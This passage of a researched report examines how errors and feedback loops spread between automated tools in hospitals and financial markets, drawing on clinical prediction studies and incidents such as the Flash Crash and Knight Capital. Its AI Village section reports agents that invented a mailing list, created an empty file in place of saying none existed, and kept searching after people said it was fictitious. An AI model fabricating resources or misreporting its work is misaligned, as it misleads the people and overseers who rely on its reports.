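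In the same study, a factual error that reached all the agents through their shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent. A mistake in a record that many tools read, such as a medicine list, therefore deserves more attention than a mistake in a message to one of them.

### The contact list that never existed

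Agents can also turn made-up information into a shared record. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, agents from several companies have their own computers, a group chat and memories that last from day to day. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written.

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet found no such list, but it created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" instead of reporting this. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the other agents and the helpdesk.

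The error persisted because the agents had saved it to their memories. In a message quoted in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a staff member told them that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory." Meanwhile, the agents overlooked real information. Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the story and emailed a picture to the others, who ignored it.

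Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search, according to Tekofsky in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Digest's review of the year. The organisers removed o3 after months of similar inventions. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, has not invented resources in this way, and says the Village proves that such behaviour can happen but does not measure how often it does.

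The agents came from three companies, so using different models did not prevent the error from spreading. Reid and colleagues suggest that a label stating who created the file and on what evidence would have helped. The other agents could then have distinguished a file Sonnet had made from one it had found. A person monitoring changes to the shared files might also have noticed that this one had no source.

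### What clinical evidence covers

The missing warfarin in the opening example is invented, but the *One note in three* census showed that scribes make errors that could carry over to a later tool. Ontario's auditor general reported that government evaluators found serious errors in transcripts from 20 AI note-taking programs while the Canadian province was choosing systems for its doctors, according to a CBC item reposted on home.social's *#aihallucinations* page. The transcripts came from a purchasing process, so they don't show how many errors reached patients' records.

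Both findings concern the notes and transcripts, not how often a billing tool or risk model accepts an error and builds on it. A later link failed in a documented case at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where alert rules could stop working without warning when staff renamed an order. No scribe was involved, but like the checker in the opening example, the rules gave no sign that their input was wrong.

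Errors could plausibly spread by other routes, but these still need to be measured. An AI scribe might write that a patient has diabetes when the patient has only a family history of it. A billing tool could turn that sentence into a diagnosis code, and a risk model that reads the codes could then raise the patient's estimated risk. A doctor who opened the record would see the diagnosis in three places, all based on the same sentence. Singh and Pawar expect medical summaries to behave like their financial reports, but they did not test any. Their chain also had nobody in the role of the doctor, who signs the note before other tools use it.

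A hospital can use pairs, as Yu and colleagues did, to measure how often errors in notes pass into billing. For example, it could take 200 signed notes that contain errors, correct a copy of each, and run the billing tool on both versions. If the codes differ for 20 of the pairs, 10% of the notes with errors pass one into billing. If the sample is typical and 31% of all notes contain errors, as in the census, that is about 3% of all notes. The hospital can also run the pairs through the risk model to see whether the errors change its estimates enough to affect treatment.

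### Choosing the checks and placing the first one

A fixed format replaces free text with a form that has required fields. In Reid and colleagues' example, a chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a flight to Sydney. In free text, the request omits the departure airport and class of travel, so the booking agent guesses and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the empty fields stop the booking until the chatbot has asked for the missing details. Reid and colleagues consider fixed formats one of the most effective ways to prevent cascading errors, though Singh and Pawar did not compare them with their own checks. The form should allow "not known" as an answer, or an agent may fill the field with a guess.

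Comparing a claim with its source has the best experimental support of the three checks here. It works well for numbers, which a simple program can match. For free text, the hospital may need a language model, which should differ from the one that wrote the text because the same model could miss its own errors. The source has to be passed along with the claim or remain available, because a reviewer without it can only judge whether the text sounds right.

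An origin label records where each item came from and whether a tool copied, calculated or generated it. Staff can use the label to trace an item to its source and check it, though the label doesn't prove that the item is true. If an item is wrong, the label also helps staff find the steps that used it, so they can rerun them after correcting it.

These checks catch different errors:

| Error | Fixed format | Comparison with the source | Label of origin |
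|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's costs given as $71.2 billion | Misses it, because the number fits the field | Catches it | Points to the filing |
| Empty file for 93 contacts | Catches it if the file must contain addresses | Catches it, because there is no source | Shows that Sonnet created the file |
| Warfarin missing from the note | Catches it if blood thinners have a required field | Catches it only if the check starts from the recording | Has nothing to label |

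The last row matters most in a hospital. A program that checks each statement in a note against the recording will find invented statements but not omissions. To catch omitted drugs, it also has to check that each drug mentioned in the recording appears in the note.

The studies disagree somewhat about where to begin. Singh and Pawar's results favour the first handoff. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents either to the agents at the start of a workflow or to one agent that REPA had selected. Giving them to the selected agent worked better with all three models, and the system also processed less text. However, the test questions contained no planted errors, so the results show where extra evidence helps most but don't establish where a check would catch the most mistakes.

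A sensible rule is to put the first check just before the step that makes a fact hard to trace or copies it to many tools. Singh and Pawar similarly recommend checking information before an agent writes it to lasting memory. In the hospital, the first check would go between the signed note and the medicine list. Software would compare the list with the drugs mentioned in the recording and those the pharmacy has recently dispensed, so the hospital must keep the recording until the comparison has run. Any difference would go to a pharmacist, since another message would add to the doctor's alert load.

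The check should be able to change what happens next. If the pharmacist confirms that the patient takes warfarin, the software should automatically add it to the medication list rather than leave a comment for someone to act on. Until the pharmacist answers, the drug-interaction checker should assume that the patient may be taking warfarin and warn the doctor that ciprofloxacin could interact with it.

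## Accounting for tools that change each other's data

Checks at a handoff look for false entries, but tools can also mislead each other through a record in which every entry is true. Suppose the sepsis alert flags a patient who is on course to lose kidney function, a doctor treats her early, and her kidneys recover. Her record now has the blood results of a high-risk patient followed by a good outcome. If the kidney-injury model flagged her too, anyone checking it against the record will count a false alarm. A new version of the model, trained on such records, will learn that patients like her tend to stay well. The two tools never exchange a message. (Trading algorithms disturb each other's data through prices, in seconds rather than months.)

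### How one tool's success becomes another's error

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would develop kidney failure under ordinary care. Tool B flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The hospital then installs tool A, which flags the same 80, and treatment prevents kidney failure in half of them.

| | Before tool A | After tool A |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with kidney failure | 100 | 60 |
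| B's correct alerts | 80 | 40 |
| B's false alerts | 120 | 160 |
| B's positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| B's sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| B's specificity | 87% | 83% |

B still flags exactly the same patients, and the only difference is that 40 people have kept their kidneys. However, a committee that saw only B's figures might well switch it off.

Retraining B could be worse. The patients it flags had an average risk of 40%, but their average in the new records is 20%. If B alerts at a risk of 30%, the retrained version may stop flagging many of them. This does little harm while A works. But if the hospital removes A, or staff start to ignore it, the risk goes back to 40% while B still estimates 20%.

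A single tool can also change its own data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to the prediction with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

Repeated retraining can also settle on a score that is accurate but unhelpful. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts a mild treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%.

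### The intensive-care simulation

The best-known estimates of the damage come from a simulation in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* by Akhil Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022). (Akhil Vaid is not the Vaid who studied cheating among agents.) The final version is *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). The simulation used the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

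The study used data from real patients but simulated the models' influence on them. Among patients whom a model had correctly flagged, software changed a share of the bad outcomes to good ones. That share combined adherence (how often doctors act on an alert) with the effect of treatment, and the researchers tried values from 0 to 75%. A share of 5%, for example, could mean that doctors acted on one correct alert in ten and treatment worked half the time. The researchers set each model to catch 90% of cases, so any damage to its performance appeared mostly as extra false alarms.

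| Scenario | Relative loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once after use | 9% to 39% of specificity | From 0.44 to 0.27 |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | 8% to 15% of specificity | From 0.63 to 0.54 |
| Using both models at once | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy | From 0.49 to 0.35 for mortality |

In the first example, false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 patients who would survive, although the model had prevented only 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. For this scenario, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one period, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it on the altered records. Performance fell in the first round or two and then levelled off. Average specificity across all rounds fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when the model prevented 5% of correctly predicted deaths,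 and to 0.41 when it prevented 50%.

Ten times the benefit did surprisingly little extra damage. One possible reason is that the simulation also included neglect, by changing the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly called low-risk, however much doctors used it. A model required to catch 90% of deaths needs a lower threshold to find such patients. But Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also did harm when there was little or no neglect.

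In the second scenario, using a model for one outcome degraded a model for another. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Preventing half of the injuries that the kidney-injury model correctly predicted turned 185 of those deaths into survivals, and the new mortality model was trained on the altered records. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient who died higher than a random patient who survived, fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed most of the loss in specificity. It would also struggle to find unaltered records to train on because, as Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* points out, nobody knows exactly how all the outcomes are related.

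In the third scenario, doctors acted on some predictions, in random order, and each action changed the patient's condition, which made the other model's prediction out of date. The scenario did not alter outcomes. Effective accuracy counts only predictions that were correct and still valid. The number of out-of-date predictions rose from 259 when doctors acted on 10% of correct alerts to 12,803 when they acted on 75%.

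That result depends heavily on the assumption that any action on one prediction invalidates the other. Two litres of fluid may well make a kidney estimate obsolete, but an extra round of observations won't. The run also included a third, dummy model and let doctors act on false alarms, which both increase the losses. Still, Vaid and colleagues sensibly propose recalculating every prediction after a change in treatment. Predicting over 12 hours instead of three days would also leave less time for another tool to interfere.

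A simulation can't show how often doctors act on alerts, which patients they choose or how much care the alerts add to what doctors would have given anyway. The alerts may add little, since doctors at the University of Michigan were already treating most of the patients whom the first Epic sepsis model correctly flagged. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data, so a hospital shouldn't apply the percentages to its own tools. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that the researchers advise developers to simulate each model's updating plan at each site.

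### Why stable accuracy is no proof of safety

A harmful tool can look better after launch. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves this and illustrates it with radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

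Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. There are 100 patients in each group:

| Alive after six months | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people have died, and the model's predictions now distinguish better between patients who survive and patients who die. The model predicted worse outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumours, and withdrawing their treatment widened the gap in survival between them and the other patients.

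The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient, a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one, and a model that leads it to treat only some. Whether a change in AUC is good news then depends on the hospital's earlier practice and on whom the model selects:

| Patients selected for treatment | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
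| High risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| High risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

In numerical experiments, harmful models appeared without unusually large treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also examine calibration, which means that among patients given a 40% risk, 40% have the outcome. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, it has been useless for treatment decisions. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whom it didn't affect.

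A hospital with several tools can't simply look up its case in the table above, because the proof assumes that nothing else changed. If another tool altered treatment in the same months, the AUC could rise or fall, or the two effects could cancel out. The hospital has to look at who received treatment and what happened to them.

Retraining can also entrench the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several such deaths, the retrained model estimates a 0% chance for similar patients. Any other mortality model trained on those records would probably learn the same thing, and its agreement with the first model could be mistaken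 for independent support.

### Measurements from live systems

These effects are hard to measure outside a simulation. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* describes a live tool that predicts deaths after surgery. Its AUC was modestly lower than in the original study. Clinicians recorded actions they took in response to its predictions, and those actions may have saved some of the patients it flagged. But the original study included a different mix of patients, so nobody can tell how much of the drop in AUC, if any, came from successful treatment.

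A randomised comparison can separate the two explanations. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used a trial at the University of Michigan's medical centre that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive check-in phone calls or none. The hospital wanted to know whether a model from Epic predicted readmission better than LACE, the score the hospital already used. Because a call might prevent a readmission, only the patients without calls showed directly how well each model worked.

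The Epic model was only moderately better, and if the hospital had used only the patients without calls, it would have needed over 1,000 patients in the trial for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 200 by including the patients who got calls and reweighting them to resemble patients without calls. The weights came from estimates of each patient's risk without a call and of how much a call would change that risk, so poor estimates would weaken the method. Averaging the models' accuracy in the two groups needed about 500 patients, but this method is biased. In a separate test on antibiotic resistance, it ranked models less accurately than ignoring the treated patients did.

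Neither study measured one live tool before and after the launch of another. A hospital can make this comparison by launching its tools several months apart, though other changes in care during those months could also affect the result.

### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy tries to recover what would have happened without tool A. In the worked example, B's original positive predictive value was 40% and its sensitivity was 80%, so it is possible to see how close each method comes:

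| How the hospital evaluates B | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All records as they stand | 20% | 67% |
| Leaving out patients treated because of A | 0% | 0% |
| A random group without A (on average) | 40% | 80% |
| Causal model, correctly assuming that treatment prevents half of cases | 40% | 80% |
| Causal model, wrongly assuming that it prevents a fifth | 25% | 71% |

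Leaving out the treated patients would remove all of B's correct alerts in this example, which is extreme because A and B catch exactly the same cases. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, neither leaving out such patients nor marking them in the data fully restored the retrained model's performance.

**Recording what happened.** The other remedies mostly depend on good records. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording whether the clinician considered the prediction, what treatment the clinician intended, what the patient received and the reasons for any departure. Storing the score is not enough, because the clinician may never have seen it, and a log that it appeared on a screen doesn't show that the clinician used it. Even when the treatment matches the recommendation, the clinician may have chosen it independently.

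Overall rates can also mislead. In an example from Yang and colleagues, doctors follow 70% of recommendations under each of two policies. Under the first, they follow 90% of recommendations for patients whose risk falls by 20 percentage points with treatment, and 50% for an equally large group whom treatment doesn't help. Under the second, these shares are reversed. Although the overall rate is the same, the first policy has 4 fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients, so the hospital needs a record for each patient. The record should cover all the tools, because B's owner can't interpret B's results without A's log. To avoid adding to the alert load, software can record orders and opened alerts automatically and ask for a reason only when a doctor departs from the advice.

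Even a good log doesn't provide a comparison group, so the sepsis study of TREWS could not determine how much quick responses to the system's alerts helped.

A hospital can keep a comparison group, called a hold-out group, of patients for whom it deliberately doesn't use a score. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the score, and the hospital retrains the model only on this group's records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, since the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them.

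If the hospital withheld A from 100 random patients in the worked example, about 10 would develop kidney failure and B would flag 8 of them. With so few cases, B's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A would have saved about four of those 10 patients. A larger group would give a more precise estimate but harm more people.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that using a hold-out group is often more ethical than refusing to, because an inaccurate model harms everyone who is scored, while a hold-out limits the harm to a few. Under their assumptions, the total harm grows at most in proportion to *N*^(2/3) for *N* patients, so a population eight times as large would see at most about four times the harm. A hold-out group therefore suits a national score better than a single ward's.

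The patients whose scores are withheld may see it differently. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose these patients. A random sample represents the population best, but it means withholding scores without consent. Choosing whole hospitals gives everyone in one place the same care but creates differences in care between places. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers are rarely typical, so the retrained model may be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues add that if missing an intervention could cause direct harm, even consent may not justify a hold-out.

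The Michigan trial was easier to justify because it tested phone calls that the hospital already used. The ethics board classed it as quality improvement and waived consent. Withholding a sepsis alert known to save lives would be much harder to defend.

The hospital also has to decide which tool to withhold. Withholding A shows whether B still predicts the risk it was built to predict. But if A is permanent, keeping A and withholding B is more useful, because that shows the risk that remains for B to reduce.

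When a hold-out is unacceptable, the hospital may be able to compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who should be similar apart from the alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models that change during use. The method works only if clinicians can't adjust a model's inputs to move a patient across the threshold, and it provides little information about patients far from the threshold.

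**Modelling the treatment.** A causal model estimates each patient's risk with and without treatment. In the worked example, 40 of the 80 treated patients developed kidney failure. If treatment prevents half of cases, all 80 would have developed it without treatment, which restores B's original figures. This method doesn't require withholding alerts from anyone, but the result is only as good as the estimate of the treatment's effect. Balcarcel and colleagues say that this estimate should ideally come from randomised trials, because doctors may have chosen the treatment for reasons missing from ordinary records.

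Building a treatment's effect into the model can also make its predictions less accurate. People who take blood pressure drugs often have a higher risk than those who don't, because they already have high blood pressure, so an ordinary model may associate the drugs with higher risk. Forcing the model to treat the drugs as protective is causally right, but it discards information about who is at high risk. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) proposes using an ordinary model for the first prediction and a separate one for later changes in treatment.

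A hold-out is hard to justify for the sepsis alert and the kidney-injury model, so the hospital should start with the log and use trial results to estimate the effect of treatment. It should record the date each tool went live or changed. It should not retrain the kidney-injury model on later records without accounting for the sepsis alert. Before switching to a retrained version, it can run the old and new versions on the same recent patients and ask a kidney specialist to review the patients that only the old version flags.

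## Limiting feedback loops between fast automated tools

A change in treatment can take months to affect the records that a hospital tool learns from, but a trading algorithm can take only a fraction of a second to change the price that a second algorithm uses. The second algorithm's response then changes the price for the first, creating a feedback loop. Some loops calm a market, as when lower prices attract buyers, but others push prices further in the same direction with each cycle.

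### Two pricing rules that raise each other

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp online. Shop A wants to be the cheapest, so its software sets a price 2% below shop B's. Shop B has better reviews, and its software sets a price 10% above shop A's. If A starts at $100, B charges $110, A moves to $107.80 and B moves to $118.58. Each round multiplies both prices by 0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078, so after 30 rounds A charges about $952.

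If one rule sets its price at *a* times the other's, and the other sets its price at *b* times the first's, prices rise without limit when *ab* is above 1 and fall towards zero when it is below 1. If B charged only 1% more than A, A would charge about $74 for the lamp after 30 rounds. Testing either rule on a list of a competitor's past prices would not reveal this feedback, because those prices don't change in response to the rule.

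The same thing happened on Amazon in 2011 to *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Eisen reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a member of his laboratory found two new copies on sale, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54. The new copies came from two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Together these changes multiplied the prices by about 1.268 each day, so they doubled about every three days.

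Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If both sellers had kept their pricing rules, bordeebook's price would have returned to its peak in 51 days.

Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if anyone placed an order, which would make a 27% markup sensible. Neither program had a maximum price, and a maximum in either one would have ended the loop.

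### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In a market, a feedback loop between automated tools can cause real losses within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered in about twenty minutes, with no news that could explain it. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated together. Their findings, dated September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, begin with one large sale.

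At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

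High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells very quickly and seldom holds much for long, were among the first buyers. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. According to the staff report, in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program could sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

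A simple model gives an idea of how strong this loop can be. Suppose other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells adds *k* contracts to the next minute's volume, including resales. The program's sales per minute, *S*, settle where

*S* = 0.09 × (10,000 + *kS*), or *S* = 900 / (1 − 0.09*k*)

If every buyer keeps what it buys, *k* is 1 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, *k* is 5 and the program sells about 1,640 a minute. Above *k* = 11, sales grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. It finished in about 20 minutes, according to the staff report. The same fund had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

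Other traders spread the fall to the share market by buying the cheap contracts and selling shares or funds that hold shares. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the pause begins when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise move the price by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning. In a letter, CME Group, which owns the exchange, reported that trading resumed at 1,056.75, three-quarters of a point higher, and that the price reached 1,097 three minutes later.

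The timing suggests the pause helped, although a single event can't rule out that prices were about to recover anyway. The pause did not protect shares, which trade elsewhere. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary investors whose orders were set to sell automatically if the price fell. By 3:08, most prices had returned to normal.

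### Disputes over the cause

In its reply to the staff report, CME Group (2010) played down the fund's sale, noting that it made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 9% of trading while it lasted. The second figure is a weak defence because the program was designed to stay near 9% of volume, so its share would have looked modest however fast it sold.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides, for the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days, but slower market makers, which also buy and sell through the day without building up large positions, changed their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Because the high-frequency traders behaved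 the same way in the crash as before it, a test of their algorithms on an ordinary day would have revealed no problem.

The staff report's account of the E-mini drew partly on an early version of the analysis in their paper, so the paper is not fully independent support for the report. Nanex, which sells market data, disputed part of that account, arguing that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders did.

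Other researchers put more weight on the links between markets. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue that traders stopped exploiting price differences between markets, so a seller in one could no longer reach buyers in another. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, Madhavan (2012) found that the spread of trading across many venues helped explain the most extreme price movements. Both accounts are compatible with a large sale having triggered the crash.

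In 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to trade. The CFTC's complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, alleged that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020). A judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

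Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he placed deceptive orders, but not how much they moved the market that afternoon. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, consider it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash and find that the data fit the staff report's explanation. The case is also a warning to auditors, because soon after the crash CME Group reviewed a period containing more than three million system messages and reported no evidence of improper activity.

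A minimum price or a maximum selling pace would have reduced the danger by slowing the fund's program as the market fell, whether the fall came from the fund's own sales, Sarao's orders or a breakdown between markets.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of an interaction between its own old and new code. Sculley and colleagues describe the old code as experimental, but the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes it as a function Knight had once used routinely.

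The function, called Power Peg, was part of the software that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

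On 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. Each mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, 4 million of which led to trades. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but Power Peg never received this information, which would have stopped it. It therefore failed for a different reason than the lamp sellers' programs, which responded too much to each other.

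Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit wasn't connected to any system that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The software kept trading while the technicians looked for the cause. The technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The flag now switched on Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

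The trades also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own.

The SEC points to several cheap measures that could have prevented or limited the loss. A second technician could have found the missed server. A program could have compared the orders leaving the software with those entering it. Staff also needed clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, since the loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

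Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, but it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order-sending software went wrong. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

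### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Knight's order-sending software lacked basic controls. Citigroup had many, but its London trading firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a trader meant to sell a group of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the quantity field, creating a $444 billion order for 349 different stocks.

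| Step | What happened | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up with 711 warnings | The trader overrode every warning that allowed it | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits in the order system | They blocked part of the order | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing the total | The trader clicked "OK" | $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading system | They blocked seven orders | $189 billion |
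| Checks during trading | They suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | The rest |
| Cancellation after 14 minutes | The trader noticed the mistake | None, but $1.4 billion had been sold |

The controls and the cancellation stopped 99.7% of the mistaken order, but the rest was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Meanwhile, Citigroup's own staff were searching news services for the reason. The mistake cost the firm $48 million.

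The pop-up was a severe case of alert stacking. It showed only 18 of its 711 lines at once, and a trader could dismiss the whole pop-up without scrolling down. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings came from limits that nobody could override, but they were mixed in with hundreds of warnings that any trader could override.

Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important control, a fixed limit on the total value of such an order, which the New York desk had. London did limit each stock in the order to $2 billion, but the 349 stocks averaged about $1.3 billion each, so most of the order could pass. Similarly, five service agents can each stay within their allowance and together exceed the cap.

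Human monitoring also failed. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it failed to act on 284 alerts. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Citigroup had also loosened one important limit when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since.

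The PRA criticised the firm for testing its algorithms one system at a time and never following an order through all the systems. The UK regulators together fined the firm £61.6 million. BaFin, Germany's regulator, fined a sister company nearly €13 million for lacking effective limits (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

### Side effects of the safeguards

Pre-trade limits, which block an order before it reaches the market, are the least disruptive protection because nothing has to be undone. But orders that belong together should be blocked and released together, because blocking only one can do damage. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to transfer them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff who did not know the orders were linked split the purchase in two and sent the first part.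 They noticed the rejected sale only after the market had closed. Buying 2 million shares with no matching sale pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

Price bands reject orders too far from the current price. They are better at stopping a single order at an absurd price than a flood of orders at ordinary prices. Knight Capital had a band of 9.5%, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss. It would also have missed erroneous orders at prices inside the band.

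After the Flash Crash, US exchanges gradually introduced price bands for individual shares, with a five-minute pause if trading stays at the edge of the band. On 24 August 2015, when the market fell sharply at the opening, these rules triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, by the SEC's count. A fund is hard to value while trading in some of the shares it holds is suspended, so the pauses probably added to the confusion that morning.

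A pause can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted all share trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day when it moved by 7%. On the rule's first day, the index fell by 5%, trading stopped, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of reopening. The same happened three days later, and the regulator suspended the rule. After the first halt, investors had good reason to sell quickly, because they might soon be unable to sell at all. The E-mini pause gave traders less reason to rush, since it was over in seconds and ended with an auction that collected new orders.

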